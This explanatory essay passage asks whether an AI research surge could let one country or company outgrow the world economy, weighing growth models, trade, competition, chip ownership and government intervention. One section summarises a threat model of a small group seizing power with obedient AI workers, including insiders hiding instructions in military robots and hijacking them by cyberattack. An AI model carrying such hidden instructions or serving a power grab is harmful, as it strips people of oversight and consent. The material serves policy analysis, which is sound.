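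The tenfold figure relies on falling prices. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 in less than three years, but thinner profit margins could explain some of that drop. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say in a footnote that halving the compute needed to run a model requires four times as much effective training compute. They estimate that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so by this rule the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

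They then consider the ten years after AI matches the combined effort of human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year. They calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, since discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate each other's work. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

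The exact growth rate hardly affects this conclusion, because even 2.5-fold growth a year comes to almost 10,000-fold in ten years. The conclusion depends more on how much extra thinking can achieve when experiments are slow. In an alternative model that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before discoveries get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this model no longer makes a clear case for a century of progress in a decade.

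### When the leader's economy pulls away

All of those figures are for the world as a whole and don't say who would benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this with a toy model of two economies on the same path, with one of them a fixed time ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, the larger economy always stays the same number of times larger. But if growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. They use the formula

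E(t) = e^(t²)

where E is the size of the economy and t is time. If the leader is one unit of time ahead, it is e^(2t + 1) times as large as the follower. That is 2.7 times at t = 0, about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

This model makes the strong assumption that the follower gets no better at catching up. If copying let the follower shorten its delay to a quarter of a unit by t = 2, the leader would be only about 2.9 times as large as the follower.

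Trade weakens the argument too. Forethought points out that smaller countries can trade with each other and grow as one large economy, so a country probably needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States has about 25%. Forethought calculates that a rise in share comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would take it to about 70%. But to outgrow the others, a country would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking many profitable sales by its own companies.

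### Taking power with AI workers

A small group could also turn AI into power by means other than economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *Could a Small Group Use AI to Seize Power?* (2025). Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If loyal AI systems did this work, the dictator would no longer need these people's consent.

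This could happen in several ways. A head of government could order military robots to suppress an uprising. Insiders at the company that built the robots could hide instructions in them, or a foreign government could take control of them through a cyberattack. In the most extreme case, a frontier AI company could build its own automated army.

Such a group would need more than compute. It would also need AI systems that would obey it, and few other people with equally capable systems to stop it. A company might own most of the world's chips and still be unable to seize power if outsiders could inspect its models' instructions and rivals could run comparable models. But a company that gained a large lead from an AI-driven surge might have many more capable AI workers than anyone else, including the government that was supposed to supervise it.

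### Rivals and customers

The simplest objection to this is that methods spread, often within months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that this would change once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and so nobody could leak them or take them to a rival. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reply is a good one about leaks, but it doesn't address distillation.

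If several companies have good models, their customers may get most of the benefit. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work, which would cost $50–100, for $1–10. A company without competitors might charge $45 for it. With several competitors, the price would fall towards the cost of running the model, and the customer would keep most of the savings. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), business leaders said their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch.

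The same could happen between countries. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories. The robots would be in Germany, but a single American company might charge enough for this help to take most of the profit. If several American companies competed, the German factories might keep most of it.

### Chip owners and governments

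Low prices depend on a good supply of chips. If customers want more AI work than the available chips can do, prices stay high and much of the money goes to whoever owns the chips. Fortune (2026) reported in August that cloud providers were capturing the first commercial returns from AI, while chipmakers profited by selling them equipment. IBM's customers had postponed software purchases to secure AI infrastructure before prices rose, and IBM's shares fell 25% in one day. Competition between AI developers can therefore reduce their profits without spreading the gains very widely.

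A developer that rents its chips would have to bargain with their owner over the profits from a surge. If B rents its million chips from A, then when the contract ends, A can raise the rent to take a share of what B's secret method earns, or keep the chips for itself. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may already be paying a large premium for Colossus.

Governments are in a stronger position than either of them. They can tax the gains, restrict exports, or take control of a company they consider dangerous. Forethought expects a government to have strong national security reasons to intervene if a company were gaining the industrial power to build a military. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Intervention could also concentrate power further if a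 government took over the leading company's AI workers and answered to nobody.

### From better research to more output

A surge in AI research might not make the company behind it much richer. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains could be narrow, in which case the company would have AI systems that were superb at AI research but products that customers valued only a little more than before. Without much extra revenue, it couldn't buy many more chips, and its lead in compute would stop growing.

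Physical industry is another limit, although AI could eventually speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a $100,000 robot that works five times as many hours as a person paid $50,000 a year. It would do $250,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in less than six months, even after $25,000 in running costs. But new factories and power plants take one to three years to build. If automated factories took two years to copy themselves and used three-quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. That would be extremely fast for an economy but slow compared with the software surges that forecasters describe.

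*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident such growth will happen.

Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its capital every month. Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double at that stage. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later noted that faster growth is more plausible after a software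 intelligence explosion.
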